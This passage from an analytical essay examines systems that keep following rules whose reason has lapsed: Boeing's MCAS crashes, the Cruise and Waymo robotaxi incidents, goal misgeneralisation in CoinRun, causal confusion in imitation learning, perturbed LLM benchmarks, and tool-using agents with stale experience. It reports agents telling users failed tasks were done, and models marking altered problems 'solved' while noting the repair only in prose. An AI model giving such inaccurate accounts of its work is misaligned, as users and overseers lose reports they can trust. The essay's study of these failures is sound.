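Automated systems can also keep carrying out a response after the reason for it no longer applies. Their logs often show what they measured and how they responded, second by second. It is usually harder to find out what their designers and operators knew, especially when the main source is the company's own account.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). If a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The rule made sense when the angle really was too steep, but MCAS used only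 one of the aircraft's two angle sensors on each flight.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 21 degrees too high. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the captain's stick shaker started to warn of a stall as the nose wheel left the runway, and the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. About two minutes later the crew retracted the flaps, and the stabilizer moved nose-down for 10 seconds. The crew extended the flaps again for almost two minutes, then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS, an automated flight control function, pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

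MCAS kept acting because the pilots' corrections reset it. If the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds after a pilot used the electric trim switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS acted again. The caretaker with the boiler had enough evidence to give up on the reset button after three failures. More than 20 corrections in a row were likewise good evidence that the sensor reading was wrong, but MCAS did not use them.

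For about five minutes, the captain kept the aircraft under control, usually by trimming the nose up for at least as long as MCAS had trimmed it down. He mostly kept the trim setting above 5 units (a lower number means more nose-down). He then handed control to the first officer, who had spent much of that time reading a checklist and talking to air traffic control.

| Seconds before the recording ended | Automatic nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up trim | Lowest setting | Pull on the control column |
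|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 | Not given |
| 39 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 2.9 | 65 pounds |
| 27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 pounds |
| 11 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 93 pounds |

American rules allow a design to require at most 75 pounds of pull from the pilot, and only for a short time. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing expected pilots to stop this kind of fault, and its safety analysis followed FAA guidance in assuming that a crew would respond within three seconds. The captain pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first acted, but he did not use the trim switches until the stabilizer had been moving for 10 seconds, and neither pilot identified the problem as a runaway stabilizer. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts nose-down electric trim. Boeing had to disable that feature while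 MCAS was operating, so a pilot's most natural reaction no longer stopped the movement.

Boeing had some warning that the three-second assumption was optimistic. The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to the fault in a simulator, and had called the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about these early trials, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. The committee gives the official assumption as four seconds, perhaps because it includes a second for noticing the fault.

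The tests behind Boeing's safety analysis were also easier than the real emergency. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing moved the stabilizer in a simulator but did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause the movement, so the test pilots did not face the stick shaker or the airspeed and altitude warnings that the reading would also trigger. Boeing's engineers and pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that a pilot would fully correct each one. During development, Boeing had raised the limit on each activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The stabilizer could move only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two uncorrected activations were enough to move it to its limit.

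The accident involved both a false angle reading, which MCAS responded to, and a rule applied outside its range. The assumption about pilots may be reasonable for a single obvious fault, but Boeing applied it to a fault that arrived with several misleading warnings. The checklist Boeing expected crews to use was for a stabilizer that moves continuously, whereas MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts and stopped whenever a pilot trimmed. The warnings on the display pointed to an airspeed problem, and the first officer was working through the checklist for that.

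The aircraft could have detected the false reading by comparing it with that of the right-hand sensor, which was working. Sensor faults of this kind were rare. Boeing knew of 25 false or unexplained stick shaker activations around take-off in 17 years, about one for every 10 million flight hours, and most were due to angle sensors. Relying on one sensor might have been defensible if pilots could reliably cope when it failed. But the second sensor was already on board, so comparing the two would have been a simple safeguard against a fatal crash.

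Several people also had a chance to notice the fault. An engineer had fitted the faulty sensor the day before, and the required installation test should have revealed the error. He said the result was satisfactory, but the photographs he supplied as evidence showed a different aircraft.

That evening, another crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta with the same fault. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise it, even with a third pilot in the cockpit, who pointed out that the aircraft was diving. The captain then cut off the electric trim, and the crew finished the flight trimming with a hand wheel. Afterwards, he reported the airspeed and altitude warnings, but not the stick shaker or what he had done to stop the diving. The next morning's crew therefore had to solve the problem again, as the crew at Three Mile Island had after Davis-Besse. Their manual didn't mention MCAS, because Boeing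 had proposed leaving it out and the FAA had agreed.

Boeing had issued a bulletin about the runaway stabilizer procedure before Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019. The left sensor failed again, and this time its reading was off by about 59 degrees. According to the NTSB, the pilots discussed the cutout switches after the second MCAS activation and apparently used them. But the stabilizer was still tilted nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, a summary of the official investigation, adds that the engines stayed at take-off thrust while the controls became harder to hold. About 32 seconds before impact, two short trim inputs showed that the electric trim was on again. MCAS acted five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died. The crew had a better chance because they knew the right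 procedure, but they still had to complete it under severe physical strain.

Boeing has since changed MCAS to act only if both sensors agree, which protects against one false reading. It also limited MCAS to one activation in response to a false angle, and pilots can always override that activation with the column. These limits matter if both sensors are wrong or the comparison fails.

### The Cruise collision

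On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the car had correctly tracked both the woman and the other vehicle before the impact.

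According to Carrier Management (2024), the car then slowed slightly just before it hit her, ran over her with its left wheel and stopped. But its software had classified the frontal impact as a side collision, and its response to a side collision was to pull over. The car drove forward about 20 feet at 7.7 miles an hour, as Electrek (2024) reports, dragging the woman underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

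Pulling over is a reasonable response to a minor side collision, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. In this case, the cue for pulling over was false. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* says that Exponent found no problem with the sensors. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible in a side camera's images from the impact until the car stopped, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track her. A second camera might not have helped if the same software had misinterpreted its images too.

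The rule was arguably also too broad. A pedestrian had been in front of the car a moment earlier and the software had lost track of her position, which was a reason to stay still after any kind of collision. A rule against moving until the car had located her would have prevented the dragging even with the wrong classification, though it would sometimes leave the car blocking a lane. The software also failed to detect that the car was already in the lane beside the kerb, so it overestimated the benefit of pulling over.

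At 7.7 miles an hour, a car covers 20 feet in less than two seconds. Even allowing for the time to pick up speed, a remote employee would have had little chance to see the problem and intervene. The designers were best placed to notice it before the car went into service, if they had tested what the car did after losing track of someone it had just hit. According to the report, as quoted by IoT World Today, an attentive human driver would have known about the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. This is probably true of most drivers, but the driver who first hit the woman left the scene.

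Cruise released the findings, but without everything outsiders would need to check them. Koopman (2024) notes in his own study of the crash that the published version of Exponent's analysis has redactions. Cruise also hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine its dealings with regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

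Regulators had even less information at first. Cruise tried to show them a video that included the dragging, but technical problems kept some of them from seeing it. According to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, staff did not then describe the dragging aloud, although the law firm found no proof that they meant to mislead anyone. Someone who knew only about the first impact would have seen a crash that the car could hardly have avoided, and no sign that a safety response had gone wrong.

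### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the car may also request confirmation before it crosses. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up. The resulting delays for some cars added to the congestion.

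The cars correctly recognized that the lights were dark, and they were right to treat the junctions as four-way stops. The trouble came from the rule about asking for confirmation, which Waymo had adopted as a precaution early in its deployment. Waymo says this approach had worked in smaller outages, presumably because few cars asked at the same time and each one got a quick answer.

Suppose a remote team can answer 40 requests a minute from cars. If 30 arrive each minute, most cars will wait only briefly. If 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes 15 minutes to answer. These figures are invented, but they show how a rule can fail suddenly when demand exceeds the team's capacity, even though every car behaves exactly as it did the day before.

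The caretaker's engineer charged a fixed price, but here the time a car waited for a check depended on how many other cars were requesting one. Requesting a check makes sense when the answer takes a few seconds, even if the car's confidence is high, but when the answer takes 15 minutes and the car is blocking a junction, it may be better for the car to take its turn or find somewhere to park.

A single car could not easily have detected this, because it had data on its own delay but not on the whole queue. Waymo was much better placed to notice, because hundreds of requests about dark traffic lights in the same city suggest a blackout. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, raises the related problem of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A system that treats each car as independent may have trouble determining which one has to move first.

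Waymo temporarily stopped the service, had its cars park and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began sending the whole fleet information about regional outages so the cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This removes many of the requests that caused the backlog. But it also gives the cars a new cue that could be wrong or out of date, and gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake.

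Waymo does not disclose how often a confirmation check had changed what a car was about to do. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how much safety the company gave up by making checks less frequent. It also does not say how many cars got stuck, how long they waited or how many requests they made. The 7,000 successful crossings do not show how many attempts went badly.

### An outdated wiki at Amazon

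A software agent that looks up instructions can pass on a rule after the reason for it has gone. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) summarised a Financial Times report on several outages at Amazon's online shop, some of which the newspaper linked to AI coding tools. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki", and that none involved code written by AI.

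A version of this statement in Fortune (2026) refers to "an agent" instead of "an AI tool". In both versions, a person acted on the advice, so the incident is not evidence that an agent carried out an outdated instruction by itself.

If the wiki had once been right, its instructions lost their rationale when Amazon's systems changed, and the page was then a masked indication for the tool. But "inferred" could also mean that the tool drew a conclusion the page never supported, even when it was current. That would be an ordinary reasoning error, and updating the wiki might not have prevented it.

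The engineer might have caught the mistake by checking the advice against the live system. Reading the original page might also have helped, since an old date or the name of a retired program can show that a document is outdated. An AI tool's answer can easily leave out such details. The people responsible for the page had the best chance to prevent the problem, because they could have corrected the page when the system changed, before anyone relied on it.

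Amazon says that the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems let a user's error have a wider effect than it should have. This is partly fair, because an engineer could have followed an old wiki without any AI tool, and limiting the effect of a single mistake would help whatever its source. But the tool may have made the outdated advice easier to find or more convincing, and Amazon does not say whether it did.

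The statement also does not identify the outage, the tool or the advice. According to Fortune, more than 22,000 users reported problems during one outage earlier that month. Amazon blamed that outage on a software deployment at the time and has not connected it to the wiki. Fortune also reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document for the meeting about the outages, and that a reference to AI-assisted changes was missing from the later version. Amazon disputes the newspaper's coverage and says that it corrected some of its claims.

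To show that the engineer followed a rule whose rationale no longer held, an investigator would need the wiki page, the tool's answer and a record of how the system worked that day. Amazon has published none of these, but an experimenter who changes a tool or its documentation can record all three.

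## Experiments on trained policies and language models

Researchers who train a program can choose everything it encounters in training, then change one thing and record what it does. Their experiments include some of the clearest cases of a rule persisting after the reason for it is gone. They also show that a program with a perfect training score can still have this problem.

### A coin at the end of the level

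*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing learning programs. In the original version, a character starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. It earns a reward only for collecting the coin.

A program trained on this game could learn the rule "go to the coin" or the rule "go right". Both earn the full reward in every level. Each level is equally likely to end well under either rule, so in the caretaker's calculation it multiplies the odds between them by one, and after 100,000 levels the odds are unchanged. Which rule the program learns therefore depends on the network and the training method, and moving right is probably easier to learn than recognising a coin.

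In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, then tested them with the coin in a random place. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

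An agent that stops acting competently in new conditions has a different problem from one that keeps pursuing an old goal. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues compare how well two explanations fit the agent's path: that it is pursuing some goal, or that it is running a fixed program with no goal. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that a policy that kept walking to the goal's old location was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a single route and got stuck. They acknowledge that the calculation is impractical for anything much larger.

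The agent may have learned to go right, or it may have learned to head for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall, and it kept moving right in all 114 cases where it got that far. Their training method also produces a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest values next to the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The same round of training had therefore produced two different substitutes for the coin, moving right in the agent and being near the wall in the critic.

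The score alone can understate the failure. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent still got the coin in 59 percent of levels where the coin was placed at random, because it often ran into the coin on its way through the level. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.5 percent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

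Another game from Langosco and colleagues is a closer example of an outdated rule. The agent collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens with one. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

The comparison with people is limited because these agents had finished learning before the test began, so no number of missed coins could change what they did. The baker, by contrast, could notice that her loaves brown evenly, and a stored-value learner would give up after enough unrewarded trials.

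Whether the agent made a mistake is also open to question. In one maze, the reward in training was a yellow line, and the test offered a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89 percent of the time. Its training had not established whether colour or shape mattered, and a person with the same experience could reasonably have chosen either.

### How much variety is enough?

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the results. Such a small share is surprising because an agent that ignores the coin would still have an almost perfect average score. If it runs into the randomly placed coin 55 percent of the time, it will miss the coin in only 0.9 percent of all training levels (0.02 × 0.45). But in a set of 100,000 levels that still makes 900 failures, and in each of them "go to the coin" would have worked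 better than "go right".

The amount of variety needed depends on the game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the coin experiment and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find them anywhere. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where the goal was cheese in the top right corner, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

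A training program could also search for levels where following the cue doesn't lead to the goal, and use them more often. This should help when such levels are rare. But the search can only find levels that the game can produce. If the game always puts the coin at the right-hand end, no search will find a counterexample, so someone has to think of moving the coin first. The instructors who trained the Three Mile Island operators were likewise limited to situations their simulator could produce.

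### Braking because the brake light is on

Some programs learn by copying an expert instead of by earning rewards. In the simplest form, behavioural cloning, a network trains on recordings of an expert and learns to predict the expert's actions from what the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that giving such a network more information can make it perform worse.

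"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" describes two imaginary self-driving cars, each controlled by a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. One network's input shows the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other network gets the same picture with the dashboard covered. The second network drives well, but the first learns to brake only when the brake light is already on.

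Training would favour such a useless rule because it can match the recorded driving better than the correct rule does. In a hypothetical recording of 1,000 frames, the driver brakes for 50 frames in a row because of a pedestrian. The light comes on one frame after the driver starts braking and goes off one frame after the driver stops braking, so "brake when the light is on" gives the wrong answer in only two frames. Pedestrians are harder to recognise than a light, so "brake for pedestrians" might fail in five. The light rule would then be 99.8 percent accurate, compared with 99.5 percent for the pedestrian rule.

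When the network drives, its own actions control the brake light on the dashboard. The light is off, so the network does not brake, and the light stays off. The rule of braking when the light is on got only two frames wrong, but those were the only frames in which the driver changed what he was doing, and starting to brake is the decision that matters. Covering the dashboard helps because the network then has to base its braking on the pedestrian.

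Testing the network on new recordings would not reveal the fault, because the expert is still driving in those. De Haan and colleagues showed this with the video game Pong by printing the player's previous action in a corner of the screen. A network given this information predicted the expert's moves in new recordings more accurately than one without it, but scored lower when it played the game.

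De Haan and colleagues also cite another team's experiment in a realistic driving simulator. A network that received a history of the car's recent positions predicted the expert's actions better than one without it. When the networks drove, the one with the history covered little more than half as much distance as the other and needed 2.94 interventions on average, against 1.30. It also had more collisions, 6.49 against 3.38, but the collision numbers varied so much that they are weaker evidence. The team did not check whether the network was copying its past actions, so that explanation is de Haan and colleagues' interpretation.

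The "go right" rule had a rationale in training, because going right led to the coin in every level. The brake-light rule never had one, since the light being on was never a good reason to brake. In that respect it is more like the Clapham technician's way of handling old wires.

De Haan and colleagues trained a network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then found the best subset either by letting the network act or by asking the expert about selected situations. They report that their method needed far fewer questions than an established one. *GABRIL* (2025) addresses the same problem by using records of where people look to steer the learner towards the right part of the picture. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light. That description suits a learner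 that cannot see the hazard, but in the original example the pedestrian was visible and the learner used the light because it was easier.

### Familiar problems with one thing changed

A language model's training text includes many well-known problems and their solutions. To test whether the model has learned more than the usual solution to a problem, researchers change the problem so that it looks the same but that solution no longer works.

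*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did this with 279 competition problems. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three of them are picked at random to give a presentation, and the task is to find the probability that the three were sitting side by side. There are 120 ways to pick three people and ten sets of three neighbours, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12.

In the altered version, the three people give their presentations in a particular order, and the task is to find the probability that the first presenter was sitting next to the second, and the second next to the third. The three must still be neighbours, but the second presenter must also be in the middle. That holds for two of the six orders in which three neighbours could speak, so the answer is a third of the original 1/12, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, got this wrong in 10 of 20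 attempts. In about three of those ten, it treated the new condition as the same as the old one and answered 1/12.

Huang and colleagues also made a second set of altered problems that the original method still solved, which serves as a control.

| Model | Original | Altered, old method works | Altered, old method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94% | 95% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92% | 91% | 78% |
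| GPT-4o | 67% | 62% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 58% | 39% |

The drop in the last column overstates persistence, because those problems were also designed to be harder. To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models, all on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to applying what the model had learned without checking that it still fitted. The samples are small, but they suggest that most of the failures had other causes.

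In another test, the models received the original problem and its solution just before the altered one, much as Luchins gave people practice problems. The old solution often contained useful mathematics, so many answers changed from wrong to right, but many others changed from right to wrong. For most models the net gain was less than 5 percent.

Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, adapted a classroom test more directly. They gave three models problems such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, which take several steps, before or after problems such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, which can be solved by cancelling the sevens. The practised long method works for both kinds. Earlier examples mostly raised the models' scores, and when the models wrote out their reasoning, they took three steps whichever kind came first. Haq and colleagues interpret the extra steps as a mental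 set, but they are poor evidence of one because practice did not affect them.

The scores are also doubtful. Three of the 12 answers in the published list of problems are wrong. For example, it gives 15 as the solution to 14 + 5 + 3 = ? + 3, which should be 19. If Haq and colleagues marked the models against that list, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored 0.83 on the long sums and 0.66 on the short ones, which are the highest scores any model achieved.

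### A patient without a brain

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 medical questions in which a familiar cue points to the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes a drug that prevents blood clots, a cue that usually suggests bleeding in the brain, but this patient has no brain. GPT-4o still considered a brain bleed possible. In another, o1 proposed measuring a patient's blood pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

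The four best models, all from around the end of 2024, scored between 48 and 52 percent. Five physicians averaged 66 percent, so the questions were hard for people too. On 20 of the questions, most of the physicians were wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of those.

Kim and colleagues present the results as the Einstellung effect, but acknowledge that they haven't yet validated the test as a measure of it. The main difficulty is that the questions have no unaltered versions for comparison, such as one in which the patient has a brain, so one can't tell how much of the failure comes from the misleading cue and how much from weak medical reasoning in general. In *Experience Rot*, a study of agents with tools, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) note the same resemblance to the human effect but don't claim a shared mechanism, which is the safer position.

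### Riddles without a trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, June 2026) is an experiment with 30 matched pairs, each consisting of a riddle and a version with the trick removed. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the timing needs no explanation.

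| | Genuine riddles | Riddles without a trick |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did worse on the altered riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and usually gave the plain answer. The models answered without the extended reasoning they can do before replying, so these scores probably understate their best performance.

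This table overstates how much more flexible people are than the models. Fascendini and colleagues excluded the few answers from people who already knew the riddle, so the remaining people had no practised solution to rely on. Each person also saw three riddles of each kind in mixed order and could learn that some had no trick, while the models were given each riddle separately. A fairer test would use people who know the original riddles by heart.

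### Memory, misreading or a guess about the question

Huang and colleagues checked whether models gave the original answer because they were reciting the original text, and found almost no copied wording. For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than a tenth of the errors on the harder altered problems matched the original answer. The models more often kept the original method or assumptions than the original text.

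Memory still played a part in the riddles. When given the first 40 percent of a riddle, models could complete up to 43 percent of the riddles almost word for word. Models were more likely to solve a riddle they remembered better, but less likely to solve the version of it without the trick. This supports the practised-rule explanation more than it competes with it, because the chess players who missed the shorter mate also remembered the longer one.

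A more serious rival explanation is that models misread the altered problems, since changes that don't affect the solution can also lower scores. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated typing errors cut the accuracy of GPT-5.4 by about 15 percentage points when it used extended reasoning. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the form of mathematics problems and reported average drops of 3 percent for GPT-5.4, 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model that fails an altered problem may therefore just be sensitive to unusual text. But the altered riddles were written in ordinary sentences, and in MATH-Perturb the strongest models did about as well as before when the wording changed and the original method still worked. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) argues that reasoning models sometimes understand a changed condition but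 override it to use a familiar solution.

The model's answer may also reflect a reasonable inference that the question contains a mistake. Someone who asks how a cowboy could arrive on Friday and leave on Monday has probably misremembered a riddle, and a helpful listener might answer the riddle they meant. This explanation works less well for the round-table question, where nothing looks like an error. It does not justify the medical answers either, because about half of those questions included the option to seek more information, which would have suited anyone who suspected a mistake in the patient's notes.

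### Impossible beams

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, provide the best evidence on the newest models and on whether models are guessing that a question contains a slip. They wrote 30 pairs of engineering problems, each made up of a solvable problem and a version with one detail changed to make it impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not hold it down. The loads should lift the left end by about 3.5 millimetres, but in the impossible version a gauge shows it moving down. The models had to finish by reporting "solved" or "cannot solve", and had no warning that a problem might be flawed.

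Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each rejected all 30 impossible problems. Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of 90 between them. The model stated the flaw in all 12 replies, but in 11 it then corrected the problem, answered the corrected version and reported "solved".

This looks much more like repairing a slip than following a rule blindly. An engineer might do the same and tell the client. But five of the 11 replies mentioned the repair only in the text, outside the fields that another program would read. A program that read only the status would have received "solved" every time. A test that checks only the final answer would also have counted these replies as failures to notice the change, so some earlier results may overstate how often models miss one.

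Older and smaller models got the reasoning wrong more often. In 14 of the 30 impossible problems, Claude Sonnet 5 made a check that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In the beam problem, it took the gauge reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down. Models that could solve such problems did not always notice when one was impossible.

| Model | Ordinary problems solved (of 25) | Impossible problems rejected (of 30) |
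|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 |

The ordinary problems also test practised rules, because Yang and Wang chose ones where a textbook shortcut gives a wrong answer. Seven of the 14 models solved at least 22 of the 25. In the middle group of models, most wrong answers came from recognisable shortcuts.

### Has the gap closed?

*PHANTOM RECALL* (October 2025) still found that leading models were nearly perfect on well-known puzzles and much worse on altered ones. Prompts asking for careful reasoning reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. A year later, the difference has nearly disappeared for the best models on Yang and Wang's harder engineering problems. That test has only 25 ordinary problems and 30 impossible ones, too few to show how rare the remaining failures are.

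The gap remains on some problems. Yang and Wang also tested Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 on 20 impossible problems, each on a single textbook topic. The models failed to reject the problem in 23 of 60 replies, a much higher rate than on the harder set, and in 12 of those 23 they did not state the flaw. The MATH-Perturb and medical-question scores come from models that are now well out of date, so they do not show how current models would do on the same problems.

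Telling a model that a problem may be flawed can make it worse at solving valid problems. Yang and Wang retested four models from one company, giving them "flawed" as an available status and asking them to name the defect. Three models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

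## Experiments on language-model agents whose tools or records change

Yang and Wang gave models each engineering problem separately, so any practised shortcut had to come from training. A language-model agent can also learn a rule while it works, because a successful tool call stays in its conversation or notes as an example for next time. An experimenter who then changes the tool has a full record of the old rule, the new tool and the agent's response, which outsiders never had for Amazon's outdated wiki.

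### From "attendees" to "guests"

Xu and colleagues built three small services for agents to use: a calendar, a task list and a mail client. Each service had two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar took an event's invitees in a field named "attendees", and the other in a field named "guests".

In one run, an agent correctly scheduled a meeting using the field "attendees". The calendar then switched to the other version, and the user asked for a "Security Review" with Grace and Erin. The agent received a new tool definition (the list of fields a tool accepts) with this request. The list included "guests" and not "attendees", but the agent used "attendees" again. The calendar ignored the unknown field, returned its usual acceptance message, and stored a meeting with no participants. The agent told the user that it had scheduled the event successfully.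 Without the earlier task, the same model used "guests" and scheduled the meeting correctly.

Changes like this can happen outside the laboratory. Xu and colleagues cite a test of five working services in which four ignored an unrecognised field without returning an error. In the to-do list program Todoist, priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces and the lowest in others.

The experiment compared agents with no earlier task, agents whose earlier task ran on the current version (valid experience) and agents whose earlier task ran on the other version (out-of-date experience). An earlier task counted only if the agent had completed it correctly, so every rule had worked once. Each change ran in both directions, so the results can't be due to one version being easier. The table shows how often six models completed the final task.

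| Where the agent could find the current usage | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Only in the documentation (fields and values) | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Only in the documentation (meaning of a number) | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Nowhere | 63% | 100% | 23% |

In the last row, the documentation was incomplete. For example, it might define priority as a number from 1 to 4 without specifying which end is highest. The user had explained this during the earlier task, but the meaning then reversed. An agent that used the old meaning was making the best guess it could, like the caretaker whose status light had broken. Its mistake was not checking the stored task afterwards, where it would have seen the priority listed as "Lowest" when the user had asked for the highest.

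The first row is a clearer case of persistence, because the agent had the correct field in front of it before it acted.

Agents can benefit from remembering past work, even though out-of-date experience did worse than none. When documentation is incomplete, experience raises the success rate from 63 to 100 percent if the tool is unchanged and lowers it to 23 percent if the tool has changed. Relying on experience therefore gives better results on average as long as the chance of a change is below 48 percent (37/77), and few tools are likely to change that often between uses. When the tool definition gives the answer, agents without experience already succeed every time, so experience can't improve their success rate and may lower it.

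### Copying without checking

When the documentation was the only place to find the current fields, agents without experience searched it before their first attempt in every run. Agents with experience searched it in at most 6 percent of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid.

One agent running on GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that the tool definition no longer listed the field "duration_minutes" but kept using it. "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same," it wrote. Agents did this even when they had not read the old documentation. In most runs with a renamed field or a changed structure, the agent had not searched the documentation during the earlier task, and 61 percent of those runs still repeated the old field.

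With complete documentation and out-of-date experience, agents reported that the task was done in 347 of the 348 failed runs. They had some basis for this, since the services had accepted their calls, but a user would have had no reason to check the calendar until nobody came to the meeting. Xu and colleagues identified these reports by searching for words such as "scheduled" and "created", a crude method but probably adequate for replies this short.

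The six models differed widely, which the averages don't show. The next table covers runs with out-of-date experience. *Read-back* means that the agent checked the stored result after its first attempt. The first two columns come from tasks with complete documentation.

| Model | Read-back | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 100% | 100% | 93% |
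| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53% | 70% | 40% |
| Inkling | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 35% | 0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 23% | 25% | 2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0% | 5% | 1% |

Qwen3.8-Flash repeated the outdated call in 88 percent of the runs with complete documentation, then checked the result and corrected it, so it was no better at avoiding the old call. Among runs that used the old call across all six models, 94 of the 97 that read back the result succeeded, while 183 of the 184 that did not read it back failed. With incomplete documentation, every first attempt used the old meaning, so the 23 percent average success comes entirely from later corrections, nearly all by two models.

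### Notes, scripts and repeated success

Many agents keep experience because they need it for later tasks. Xu and colleagues tested this case with requests that depended on an earlier task, such as inviting "my review panel" after the user had named its members. Agents without experience of the earlier task succeeded in only 3 to 10 percent of these tasks, while agents with out-of-date experience succeeded far more often.

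| Where the agent kept its experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|
| In the conversation | 100% | 47% |
| In a notes file that it wrote | 99% | 72% |
| In the entries of that file that best matched the request | 96% | 76% |
| In a reusable script that it wrote, with a note | 91% | 61% |

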